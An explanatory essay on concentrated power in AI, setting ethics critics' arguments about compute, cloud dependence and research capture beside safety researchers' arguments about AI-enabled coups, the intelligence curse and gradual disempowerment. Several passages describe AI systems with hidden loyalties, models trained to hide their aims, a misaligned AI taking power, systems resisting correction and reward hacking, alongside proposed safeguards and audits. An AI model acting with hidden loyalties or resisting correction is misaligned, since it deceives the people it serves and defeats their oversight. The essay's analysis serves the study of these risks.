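# Concentration of power in AI as common ground between AI ethics and AI safety

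## The two communities and what they mean by concentrated power

Only a few companies and governments can afford to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they decide what the systems do, who may use them and on whom. Power over AI is concentrated when a few people or organisations make such decisions for many others, who can do little to contest them. Two groups have objected to this for years while distrusting each other. Ethics critics are researchers and campaigners who study the harms of AI in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of labour, and trace them to corporate or state power. Safety researchers work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, including a loss of human control over it.

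Neither "AI ethics" nor "AI safety" is a neutral label. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object that reserving "safety" for human extinction implies that a biased policing tool poses no safety problem for the people the police use it on. They add that many people, including security professionals and open-source programmers, fit neither camp. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that the simplest definition, which counts any project that aims to reduce harm from AI as safety research, conflicts with how safety researchers talk about their field.

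### Where each community came from

The ethics critics grew out of algorithmic bias research, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other. Their main venue is the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, now runs. ACM FAccT (2018) expected more than 450 people at the first meeting, held at New York University's law school in February 2018. ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens to Shape the Future* (2025) forecast more than 500 for the 2025 meeting in Athens, so the conference has grown little by the organisers' own forecasts.

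People in this field typically study a particular system and the people it sorts. They ask whether someone refused credit or parole can find out why and appeal, and whether a machine should have any part in the decision. The ACM FAccT conference lists both kinds of question in its statement of purpose, along with the "distribution of power". A well-known finding came from the researcher Joy Buolamwini, who told the US Congress in 2019 that audits had found facial recognition worked best on white men and worst on women of colour, as VentureBeat reported that year. Critics also work outside universities, at institutions such as the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google. According to TIME, DAIR studies both the poorly paid workers behind AI products and the beliefs of the people trying to build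 artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces safety researchers' fear of losing control of AI to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that more efficient machines could come to dominate their makers. The present community took shape in the early 2000s. Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, tie it to effective altruism, a movement that asks how to do the most good with limited resources, and to longtermism, the view that people in the far future count morally as much as people alive today. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, name the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as the community's founding thinkers.

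In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned their speculation into five engineering problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure its designers chose without doing the task they intended. Another is scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check.

Much of this work happened outside universities. Safety research has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) had to gather some of its safety papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Ahmed and colleagues describe a culture of web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions, supported by large donations. The best-known donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, went bankrupt in 2022 and his fund dissolved, but the community continued.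 Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that building a separate intellectual world freed safety researchers from academia's baggage but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths.

### Why they fell out

The quarrel predates ChatGPT. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) described hostility between "presentists", who thought long-term worries were overblown and a distraction, and "futurists", some of whom thought the problems they worked on were far more important than any others. It also cited earlier attempts to reconcile the two groups. The hostility became public in March 2023, when critics complained that an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models prioritized speculative dangers over harms the industry was already causing.

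Part of the dispute is about attention and money. Ethics critics argue that talk of extinction draws regulators, funders and students away from people whom AI is harming now. They note that companies which once punished employees for raising those harms have since invested in safety research. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places himself mostly among the safety researchers, responds in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He had expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but found that such demands came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. He also doubts that safety concerns crowd out ethics work, and cites two studies from 2023. One found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose in the months after the pause letter. The other was an experiment in which people who had first read about safety concerns gave more support to work on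 ethics problems. Häggström calls neither conclusive, and the first covers less than a year, which is a short time for judging where grants and careers go. Money and rivalry do not explain everything, as *Measuring the Machine* (2026) also cautions.

The deeper disagreement is over whether the catastrophe is credible. Häggström argues that machines far better than people at the skills needed to take control are possible and may arrive soon. Unless their makers take great care, such machines may pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. Staying in operation and acquiring resources help a system reach almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal would tend to resist correction. Häggström grants that nobody has strictly proven the claim about goals.

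Meredith Whittaker, one of the best-known ethics critics, has dismissed the whole idea as a "ghost story". The AI Now Institute, in *The AGI Mythology*, treats AGI as a term that companies such as OpenAI made central to their marketing. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace the AGI movement's ideals to twentieth-century eugenics and accuse the movement of centralising power while using the language of safety to escape accountability. This history is relevant to whom to trust, but it doesn't settle whether the machines would be dangerous, so Bristow and colleagues urge readers to judge the idea of AI safety apart from particular ideologies attached to it.

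The two camps mostly ignore each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to sort 3,555 papers, checked 272 by hand, and found that 95.4% did not engage substantively with the other field. Only 32 papers attacked the other field outright, and ethics papers did so more than four times as often as safety papers. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Yet about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used vocabulary from both fields, so the separation is stronger in collaboration than in subject matter.

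### Size, accountability and four kinds of power

*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023) observed that the camps tend to avoid each other's words, with some speaking of safety and others of ethics, security or economics. But both communities talk about "power". On the ethics side, the AI Now Institute criticised the industry in 2019 for concentrating power in a few companies while widening the gap between those who profit from their products and those likely to be harmed by them. On the safety side, *New 80k problem profile*, which announced Rose Hadshar's study of the subject for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, warned that AI could give a small group "unchecked power over everyone else".

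The important word there is "unchecked". A company that supplies all of a city's tap water has no rival, but it is answerable if a regulator caps its prices, an ombudsman hears complaints and voters can replace the council that grants its contract. If the regulator and the ombudsman were abolished and the contract made permanent, the company could charge what it liked without having grown at all. A tiny software firm can also have unchecked power if it decides thousands of rental applications by a method that no applicant may see.

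Statistics on concentrated power often mix measures of size with measures of accountability. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar (2025) measures size when she writes that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company as much as 1%. Her figure of almost 6 billion people living in countries without free and fair elections measures whether people can remove their rulers. In its charter, quoted in The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The word "unduly" allows some concentration, and the charter's critics can fairly ask who judges how much is undue.

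Four kinds of power recur in the debate. **Market power** is the ability to set prices and terms because customers, suppliers or workers have no better alternative. VentureBeat compared technology firms that own exclusive data with nineteenth-century railway barons, who took advantage of farmers anxious to get their crops to market.

**Control of infrastructure** means control of what others need to build or run AI, mainly chips, cloud data centres and data. A company with this power can stop a rival product from appearing by refusing a customer or serving a favoured one first, without overcharging anyone. Data is the least visible of these resources. Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, argues in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* that companies turn records from phones, cameras and household devices into predictions of how people will behave, gathering knowledge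 "from us, but not for us".

**Political influence** is the ability to shape laws, public budgets and the terms of debate. It can work through lobbying or through expertise that governments lack. In 2019 the US Department of Defense was considering ethical principles for AI from a board whose members included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Taking such advice becomes regulatory capture when firms shape the rules that should restrain them, though it is not corrupt in itself. Ethics critics have made a similar complaint about the safety community for getting sympathetic people into influential posts.

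**Coercive power** is the ability to make people comply by force or the threat of it. Police forces and armies hold this power, and surveillance extends it by helping them find the people they want to punish. By 2019 China was using facial recognition to track and detain members of its Uighur minority, and the Detroit police were testing a real-time version. States hold most coercive power but often buy the tools from companies, whose staff can object. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for detecting objects in drone footage, and the company pledged to let its contract end. Hadshar worries that AI will make such people dispensable, so that a small group with a large AI workforce no longer needs their consent.

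The four kinds of power often reinforce one another, since a firm can spend its profits on data centres and lobbyists, but one kind can also exist without another, as when a secret police force has no market share.

### Frontier models, compute, weights and licensing

An AI model of this kind is a very large file of numbers, called its **weights**. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model's output fits a vast body of examples, then adjust them further to make the model useful and keep it within limits. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer, and can also retrain it, for instance to remove the safeguards. A developer may therefore keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch for misuse and cut off customers. Or it may release the model with **open weights**, which anyone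 can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall copies, so publication is in practice irreversible. The developer need not publish the training data, so outsiders with the weights may still be unable to reconstruct how the model was made.

**Compute** is the chips and data centres used to train and run models. Training takes a large outlay at the start, and running the model costs money with every request. People who use open weights therefore still depend on the owners of infrastructure, because they can download a very large model for free but have to rent or buy the machines to run it.

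A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general models at a given time. GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023, when the pause letter used it as a reference point, but newer models have long since surpassed it.

**Licensing**, finally, requires a developer to get official permission before training or releasing certain models, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a medicine. Unlike a duty to register or to report test results, it allows an official to refuse. (The "licence" that accompanies published weights is instead a private document stating what users may do with them.) Licensing moves some decisions from companies to a public body. It can also strengthen the companies it covers if only the largest can afford to comply, and some of the critics Bristow and colleagues cite suspect that large firms emphasize existential risk partly to bring about such rules.

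## The ethics critics' case against concentrated AI power

Ethics critics argue that the present way of building AI gives a handful of companies power over people who never chose to deal with them. This approach needs enormous amounts of data and compute, and few firms own enough of either. Universities and start-ups therefore depend on those firms, and research, public debate and regulation come to favour the firms' interests. The harm falls mainly on people who already had little power. Critics can make this argument without believing that AI is, or soon will be, very capable.

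### How AI shifts power

Much of this work asks how AI systems shift power, as the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri (2020) urged her colleagues to do in the *Nature* essay *Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair*. *Nature*'s summary of the essay describes "fair" and "good" as "infinitely spacious words that any AI system can be squeezed into".

Suppose a child-protection agency buys software that predicts which parents will neglect their children. A fairness auditor would check whether the software makes mistakes equally often for black and white families. Even if it passed, the agency would know more about every family, while the families would know nothing new about the agency. Kalluri complains that researchers concentrate on giving decision makers accurate information and do little for the people the data describe. She wants those people to have the means to investigate,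 contest, influence or even dismantle a system. Her example is the advocacy group Our Data Bodies, which proposes ways for people to protect their personal data when they deal with US housing and child-protection services.

Shifting power is not always wrong. Many people would welcome software that helps a tax office find hidden fortunes, even though it strengthens an institution against individuals. Kalluri's question of how AI shifts power therefore needs to be asked together with the question of accountability. She also points out that mainstream researchers build systems that are extremely expensive to train, which adds to the power of those who can pay.

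### From scale to dependence

Meredith Whittaker, who once led a research group at Google and is now president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, centred her argument on cost. *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) attributes the celebrated advances of the previous decade mainly to data and compute held by a few companies, rather than to fundamental scientific breakthroughs. This is too strong, because the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was a real invention. But Google's own researchers published it, and it succeeded because companies could train it on vast amounts of text, so the example only slightly weakens her argument.

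The AI Now Institute gives the fullest account in *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025). *Artificial Power* dates the turn to scale to about 2012, when it became clear that more data and computing power could get much better results from existing algorithms. The biggest technology companies already had both, and they moved quickly to hire the people who knew how to use them. Brennan and colleagues argue that the pursuit of scale was a choice, and that AI could have developed in other ways.

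OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft is an example of how a start-up can become dependent. Microsoft supplied OpenAI with cloud computing at a fraction of the usual price, and in return OpenAI committed to spend billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud and gave up a share of its future revenue. By mid-2025 the companies had ended their exclusive arrangement, but Microsoft was still entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue.

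In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the compute cost. Brennan and colleagues argue that cheaper models don't undo the case against concentrated power, because the cloud owners benefit whether compute is scarce or cheap. If compute stays scarce, they control the supply. If it becomes cheap, people will use so much more of it that total demand rises, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox, and the cloud owners charge for every query. The same firms also own the search engines, office software and phones through which most people will meet AI. This argument is plausible, but it is suspiciously hard to refute, since cheap and costly compute both count in its favour. The Jevons effect is also a forecast, and demand could grow in ways that help new cloud companies or people who run small models on their own machines.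 On new cloud companies, Brennan and colleagues respond that CoreWeave, the best known of them, was deep in debt and relied almost entirely on customers such as Microsoft, with which it was trying to compete.

A second objection concerns the hundreds of smaller companies that sell AI to employers, police forces and welfare offices. Most of them run on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's servers, but that need not give the cloud providers control over them, just as a power company does not control the bakeries it supplies. Brennan and colleagues answer that cloud providers, unlike power companies, make it hard for customers to leave and route new products through their own platforms. If a consultancy such as Deloitte already does its government work on Google's cloud, adding Google's Gemini model is the easiest next step, and the government ends up with Google's AI without having chosen it.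 This explains how lock-in would spread, though Brennan and colleagues do not count how many vendors have adopted their cloud provider's AI in this way.

In 2026 the AI Now Institute applied the argument to whole countries. *Reframing Impact*, which it published with two partner organisations in January before the international AI summit in New Delhi, asks whether India's AI start-ups will be more than "barnacles on the hull" of companies that own the underlying models and machines. India's government had promoted an open protocol for digital payments as an alternative to Big Tech, but Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe now dominate the apps that customers use to pay through it. In a series published from June to September, the institute's Frederike Kaltheuner and Leevi Saari linked Europe's hopes of independence in AI to its reliance on three American cloud providers.

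### From dependence to influence

Whittaker calls the next stage capture. She argues that dependence on corporate resources gives the firms influence over the direction of AI and over the universities that want to study it, so the firms are "startlingly well positioned to shape what we do—and do not—know" about the technology and the business behind it. They need not give orders, because a professor who relies on a company's cloud credits will tend to choose questions that can be studied with them, and students who hope for a job there will notice which topics get people hired. Whittaker compares the industry's position with the US military's past influence over research, which she says was used to punish whistleblowers and discourage dissent, and she fears the same for critics of AI. *Capital and CHI* (2025) extends the idea to research on how people use computers and treats that field as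 closely tied to capital through "technological capture". The paper is theoretical and explains how capture might operate, but does not measure it.

A company that controls a model can also control what outsiders are able to check. In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it would not release to the public. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, objected that the restriction prevented independent experts from evaluating the company's claims about the model. Anthropic could have good reasons for withholding a dangerous model, but the public then has to take its word that the model is dangerous.

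Brennan and colleagues argue that companies' promises of AGI also distort public debate. They call AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a machine that will solve everything seems to justify any harm in the meantime. Eric Schmidt has dismissed concerns about data centres' effect on the climate, arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway, so a future AI has the best chance. Google opened its 2025 recommendations for US policy with what AI could do for health care, then asked for a federal law overriding the states' AI rules. Brennan and colleagues accept that machine learning already helps doctors detect cancer, but they dispute that medical progress requires the unrestrained growth of the largest AI companies.

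The critics' best evidence of industry influence on rules comes from American state politics. In January 2025, Virginia legislators from both parties proposed several bills on data centres, covering oversight, transparency and who pays for new power lines and plants. A political committee connected to an industry lobby gave state lawmakers more than $100,000. All but one of the bills failed, and the governor vetoed the one that passed, which would only have allowed assessments of a data centre's effects on water and farmland. These events do not prove that the money decided the votes, since lawmakers may also have wanted the investment.

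Indiana residents pay 7% sales tax on electricity, but since 2019 the state has exempted data centres for up to fifty years. A local utility estimated that a 1,000-megawatt centre would spend $492.6 million a year on power. The exemption would save that centre about $34.5 million a year, or more than $1.7 billion over fifty years. It is unclear how much states need such exemptions to attract data centres. Meta treated a tax exemption as a condition of building in Louisiana, but the Microsoft executive in charge of choosing sites told the New York Times that they could not think of a decision that tax incentives had settled.

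Officials also resist the firms. AI Now held a People's AI Assembly in New York in October 2026 with the media organisation More Perfect Union, and the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres. The critics have lately put much of their effort into local government, and in April the institute published model policies for states and towns that want to stop data-centre expansion. Campaigning for such rules would have little point if rules always favoured the firms.

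### Who bears the harm

Brennan and colleagues write that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us". They cite a complaint that the American Civil Liberties Union brought for a deaf Indigenous woman who had worked several seasons for the software company Intuit, with good reviews and bonuses. She alleges that Intuit turned her down for a later job because of her performance in an AI-run video interview. Research has found that such tools give lower scores to deaf and non-white applicants. A tool can have this effect without being sophisticated, because it helps decide who gets a job, and a worse tool would do more damage.

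This is why Brennan and colleagues say that their case holds "whether or not the technology even works well". It also exposes a weakness in the argument. Intuit had power over the applicant because it was an employer, and she would have been no better off if ten small cloud companies had shared the market for running the software. Breaking up the largest firms would leave many such harms in place. For these harms, the critics instead propose rules that restrict the most harmful uses and unions strong enough to negotiate over how employers use AI.

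Other harms come from scale itself. In an interview with Hao (2021), *Stop talking about AI ethics. It's time to talk about power*, Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, described AI as a product of minerals from the earth's crust and human labour. *Reframing Impact* adds that much of this labour, such as labelling data and moderating violent or abusive content, is done in poorer countries. These countries also supply minerals, and increasingly land, energy and water for data centres, while foreign firms own the resulting models.

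AI Now's co-director Sarah Myers West made the financial version of the argument to the US Senate banking committee in June 2026. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (Myers West, 2026), she argued that the public carries the risk whether or not the investment boom collapses. She cited an outside estimate that a collapse could cost American households more than $20 trillion. Many households are exposed without knowing it, for example through the state pension plans of New York and Pennsylvania, which have money in a fund that helped finance Meta's data centres in Louisiana. If the boom succeeds, it does so partly by replacing workers or making their skills worth less. Her evidence on jobs is thinner. Employers attributed 55,000 layoffs to AI in 2025, about 5% of that year's job losses, and Myers West notes that they have an incentive to blame technology for cuts they wanted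 to make anyway.

The institute's economic forecasts have held up less well than its argument about power. Brennan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI had no profitable uses and that none were on the horizon. A year later Myers West acknowledged that AI firms' revenues were growing quickly, but said they were selling below cost. Lasting profits would refute talk of a bubble, but they would also give the firms more money to spend on data centres and lobbying.

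### What researchers have measured

Two studies are the usual evidence for industry's hold on research. In the first, Abeba Birhane, Kalluri and four colleagues examined what machine-learning researchers value, using the 100 most cited papers from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. As Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), explains, they read selected sections sentence by sentence, marked every value that a sentence promoted, and recorded the authors' employers and funders. They measured agreement between readers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their score was 0.61, which researchers usually call substantial. The papers mostly promoted technical merits such as performance, and rarely discussed harm. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that authors with corporate ties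 wrote 79% of the papers.

Sampling the most cited papers suits a claim about the field's ideals, since other researchers imitate those papers. It is less useful for finding where the ideals came from. Academics with no corporate money may also value performance, and the sample does not show whether they do.

The other study, *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023), published in Science, found that industry increasingly dominates computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers, the three main inputs to research. It also found that companies were taking the lead in basic research, which had traditionally belonged to universities. Thompson told MIT Sloan that one might worry about academics being "priced out", and that the research showed this was happening. He was concerned about work that serves the public but earns nothing.

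According to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), companies carried out almost all of the most compute-intensive training runs, and papers with an industry author received about twice as many citations as other papers. Industry funding also reaches the critics' own field. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023) cites an earlier count in which 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company.

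*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) covers about 49,800 papers. Big Tech funds a shrinking share of the papers at top conferences, but researchers increasingly prefer to cite the ones it funds. Industry-funded papers also cite less and less outside work, even though outside work has grown faster. These figures suggest that the companies are gaining influence over the direction of research even as their share of it shrinks. However, the study relies on citations and on matching funders' names, which introduces errors.

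### Capture or only high costs

Every one of these findings could also have a less troubling explanation. Training large models is expensive, and expensive research tends to be concentrated in a few places. Particle physicists also depend on a handful of accelerators, and this isn't usually seen as corrupting physics. Companies' papers may attract citations because they describe models and tools that everybody uses. To separate capture from cost, a study could follow the same researchers before and after they took a company's money, or check whether funded studies of that company's products were more favorable than unfunded ones. None of the studies above did either. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020), an early statistical study, found that researchers did not disclose conflicts of interest sufficiently, but it presented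 the effect on research agendas as something "one can assume".

The critics have a good reply to the comparison with physics. Governments pay for the great accelerators, and committees of scientists decide who gets to use them. In AI, the companies that own the machines also sell the products researchers ought to be judging, and can set the terms of access. The critics add that the high cost is partly the companies' doing, since those rich in data and compute promoted the kind of research that needs the most of both. This second reply is weaker, because scaling also won by working on the tasks researchers cared about, and academics adopted it willingly. Even so, a university that cannot afford to build or inspect a frontier model cannot check a company's claims about it, whatever made the model expensive. The critics can therefore make their case about accountability without proving capture.

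The choice of explanation matters more for the remedy, because public money would solve the problem if cost were all of it. Fei-Fei Li, formerly chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, co-wrote a proposal for the US government to invest $120 billion over a decade in education, research and entrepreneurship, and warned that AI could otherwise concentrate wealth and power in an "elite few", VentureBeat reported. Brennan and colleagues are wary of public spending on AI infrastructure, which they call a hedge at best and at worst a subsidy for the companies' own bets. Their worry is reasonable where a grant pays for time on a commercial cloud, because the university still depends on the same companies. It applies much less to a publicly owned computer whose time scientists allocate themselves, as physicists do.

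## The safety researchers' case against concentrated AI power

The safety researchers' case depends on AI good enough to take over most jobs, including those of officials and soldiers, whereas the ethics critics' case holds even if AI works badly. At present, nobody can run a company, a government or an army alone. This check on power is so old that people rarely notice it, and such AI would remove it.

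Factory owners have to pay workers enough to keep them, and governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and carry weapons. This gives ordinary people leverage over those in charge, even dictators, because they can strike, evade taxes or mutiny. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who works at the research institute Forethought, described a military coup in Ghana after which discontent was so widespread that the officers handed power back to a more democratic government. He thinks that officers with sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refused to cooperate.

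*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence has helped keep governments and markets responsive, and that people underestimate its role because nobody has ever seen a society without it. The paper follows the scholar Charles Tilly, who traced representative institutions partly to the state's need for taxes and soldiers. In later examples, the authoritarian governments of South Korea and Taiwan had to educate their people to compete economically, and both countries became democracies within about two generations.

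### Revenue without workers

Taxes show how people could lose leverage without anyone deliberately taking it from them. Suppose a state's only tax is 30% of wages. In the United States, labour has earned about 60% of GDP for over a century, and at that share the tax would raise 18% of GDP. If AI did most of the work and labour's share fell to 10%, the same tax would raise 3%.

The state could still balance its budget by taxing the 90% of income that now went to the owners of AI, land and other capital at about 17%, which would raise the missing 15% of GDP. But five-sixths of its revenue would then come from owners. A strike by workers would barely reduce revenue, whereas a large AI company could put pressure on the government by threatening to move abroad. Even if the economy grew sixfold, so that the 3% of GDP collected from workers was worth as much money as the old 18%, workers would still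 supply only a sixth of the budget.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a state that earns its money from AI to one that lives on oil. Governments build schools, roads and courts partly because educated, secure people earn more and pay more tax. A government with oil wells gets its money even if its people are uneducated. Economists have found that countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies, a pattern called the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect a worse "intelligence curse" once states and firms earn their money from AI, because oil eventually runs out and needs workers to extract it, while AI would keep improving and need fewer and fewer people.

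The record of the oil states is mixed, however. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which autocrats have ruled since the 1970s. Both had natural resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the money, and infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

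Income that doesn't depend on workers therefore doesn't determine how a government treats its people. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers do what they must to stay in power, and Oman's rulers faced a credible threat of revolt. Omanis had little leverage as taxpayers but some as potential rebels. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who grants welfare under threat can later take it back, and that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would make revolts much easier to stop. If they are right about the drones, people in an autocracy would lose both kinds of leverage at once.

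Norway is the most hopeful case. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and its people have benefited directly from the wealth. But Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Other research cited in the essays found that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests that the curse has taken hold when a state's revenue looks more like that of Norway, which gets about 30% from oil, or Saudi Arabia, which gets 75%, than like that of the average rich country, which got 11.5% from corporate taxes in 2022. Norway weakens this proposed warning sign because it already meets it, despite being one of the best-governed countries in the world.

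Some jobs might survive because people want a human to do them. Most parents, for instance, would rather have a human teacher than a machine. Drago and Laine accept this but ask who would pay the teacher. Parents without wages can't, and a state that doesn't need educated workers has less reason to. Markets also serve people partly because people are both producers and consumers, and people who earn nothing buy little. In such an economy, landlords and power companies could do well by selling to AI firms while café chains went out of business.

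### Seizing power without supporters

A coup could remove people's leverage much faster. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a country, even an established democracy. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups almost never happen in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

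The three researchers also describe a slower route, in which a head of state removes the checks on his own office one at a time. Davidson's example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. The three assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Such AI was far beyond what existed in 2025, but they wrote that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

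The first of their three risk factors is an AI workforce that is loyal to one leader. Today a president needs officials to go along with him if he wants to ignore a court, and soldiers if he wants to clear the streets by force, and some of them will refuse. AI systems could replace both groups and obey whoever they were instructed to obey. A president could arrange this openly by arguing that military robots should naturally follow the commander-in-chief, and a crisis with a rival power could hurry the decision through. Davidson thinks such an arrangement would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he is not confident that the text, written long before anyone imagined robot armies, would forbid it.

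Hidden loyalties are the second factor. An AI system might appear to serve the ministry that bought it while serving someone else, most likely an executive of the company that made it. In experiments, researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but Forethought describes the deception so far as basic and easy to discover. The danger would be greatest if one developer were so far ahead that no outside auditor could examine its systems properly.

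The third is exclusive access to capabilities that would help someone seize power. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI starts to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could become very large. Companies also have a safety reason to restrict access, because releasing a tool that can hack a power grid would be dangerous, but the fewer people who have such a tool, the more power each of them has. The AI Now Institute objected to the same kind of restriction when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos.

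Davidson knows of no weapons company that has staged its own coup, and he gives two reasons. The company would need the army's soldiers to use the weapons, and several rival suppliers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, and a single dominant AI developer could remove the second. A company might also build its own forces, which Davidson called "self-built hard power" in an interview with 80,000 Hours. But he sees serious difficulties. An army would use hundreds of specialised systems, which contractors and military security staff would inspect, and someone might discover a hidden loyalty years later. A coup by a head of state looks easier because he could do most of what he needed in the open.

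Much safety research concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what its makers or users intend. Forethought's argument implies that solving this problem would not prevent a coup, because a perfectly obedient AI would also obey a would-be dictator. If the problem remained unsolved and the dictator didn't know it, his AI might eventually take power from him.

### Safeguards against a coup

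Forethought proposes rules, technical checks on whether AI systems follow them, and a wider distribution of power over AI. Developers would train their systems to obey the law and refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties. Several people would have to approve major orders to military AI, or different officers would command different groups of machines, so that no one person controlled enough of them for a coup. Governments would buy military AI from several independent developers, and independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties. Companies would also have to design their security to stop their own chief executives, which is unusual because security staff normally report to the chief executive.

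Wider access is harder to arrange when a capability is dangerous in anyone's hands. The researchers would usually make AI for planning and political strategy public, so that a ruling party could not keep it to itself. They would give hacking capabilities first to the people who protect critical systems, and they would have several government bodies supervise weapons research. They also advise against merging AI development into one project unless other risks require it. This departs from the older safety view that fewer developers are safer because they race each other less, a benefit the researchers acknowledge.

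In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, raised a problem with the rule that AI should obey the law. He pointed out that the United States exists because some colonies broke away illegally. An AI army that always enforced existing law could have prevented that, and could prevent a justified secession from a dictatorship today. Davidson conceded the point. He said that once a country has automated its army, the army's response to such a crisis will already be determined, whether or not anyone thought about it. Having the army defer to judges doesn't solve the problem, because an army that always obeyed a court would let the court stage a coup. Davidson suggested that the AI might predict what the judges would decide if they were acting in good faith, but someone would still have to define good faith.

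A leader who wants to seize power could also try to remove the safeguards first. The researchers expect some safeguards to survive, because a government cannot rewrite its contract with an AI company on its own and other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. They also think many potential plotters are opportunists who would never try without an easy chance. That is plausible for an ambitious executive, but less so for a head of state who has already jailed his opponents. Davidson said that trying to prevent such coups in countries that are already autocratic sometimes felt "a bit hopeless".

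### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which people lose their influence even though nobody tries to take it. They distinguish two ways societies come to give people roughly what they want. One is deliberate action, such as voting, joining a union or boycotting a company. The other is a by-product of societies needing people's work. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas bring a customer coffee mostly because they want to be paid, and the customer can pay because somebody needs her work too. AI that did the work better and more cheaply would directly undermine the second way, and also the first, since a strike is useless if nobody needs the strikers.

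Competition would drive the change. A company that had people check every AI decision would be slower than its rivals and lose customers. Governments would face the same pressure from rival states, and some people would use chatbots for their patient, affectionate company. Even if each choice were sensible and the AI systems did exactly what their users asked, the economy might increasingly serve AI firms' demand for land, energy and computers. People could be richer than ever and have almost no say in what the economy produced. In the worst case, AI firms would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford basic necessities.

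The argument about culture is more unusual. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could keep such an ideology alive without human followers. Their early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models, and models from other companies can now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, so it is evidence that AI can spread a pattern of behaviour, but much weaker evidence that an ideology could survive without people.

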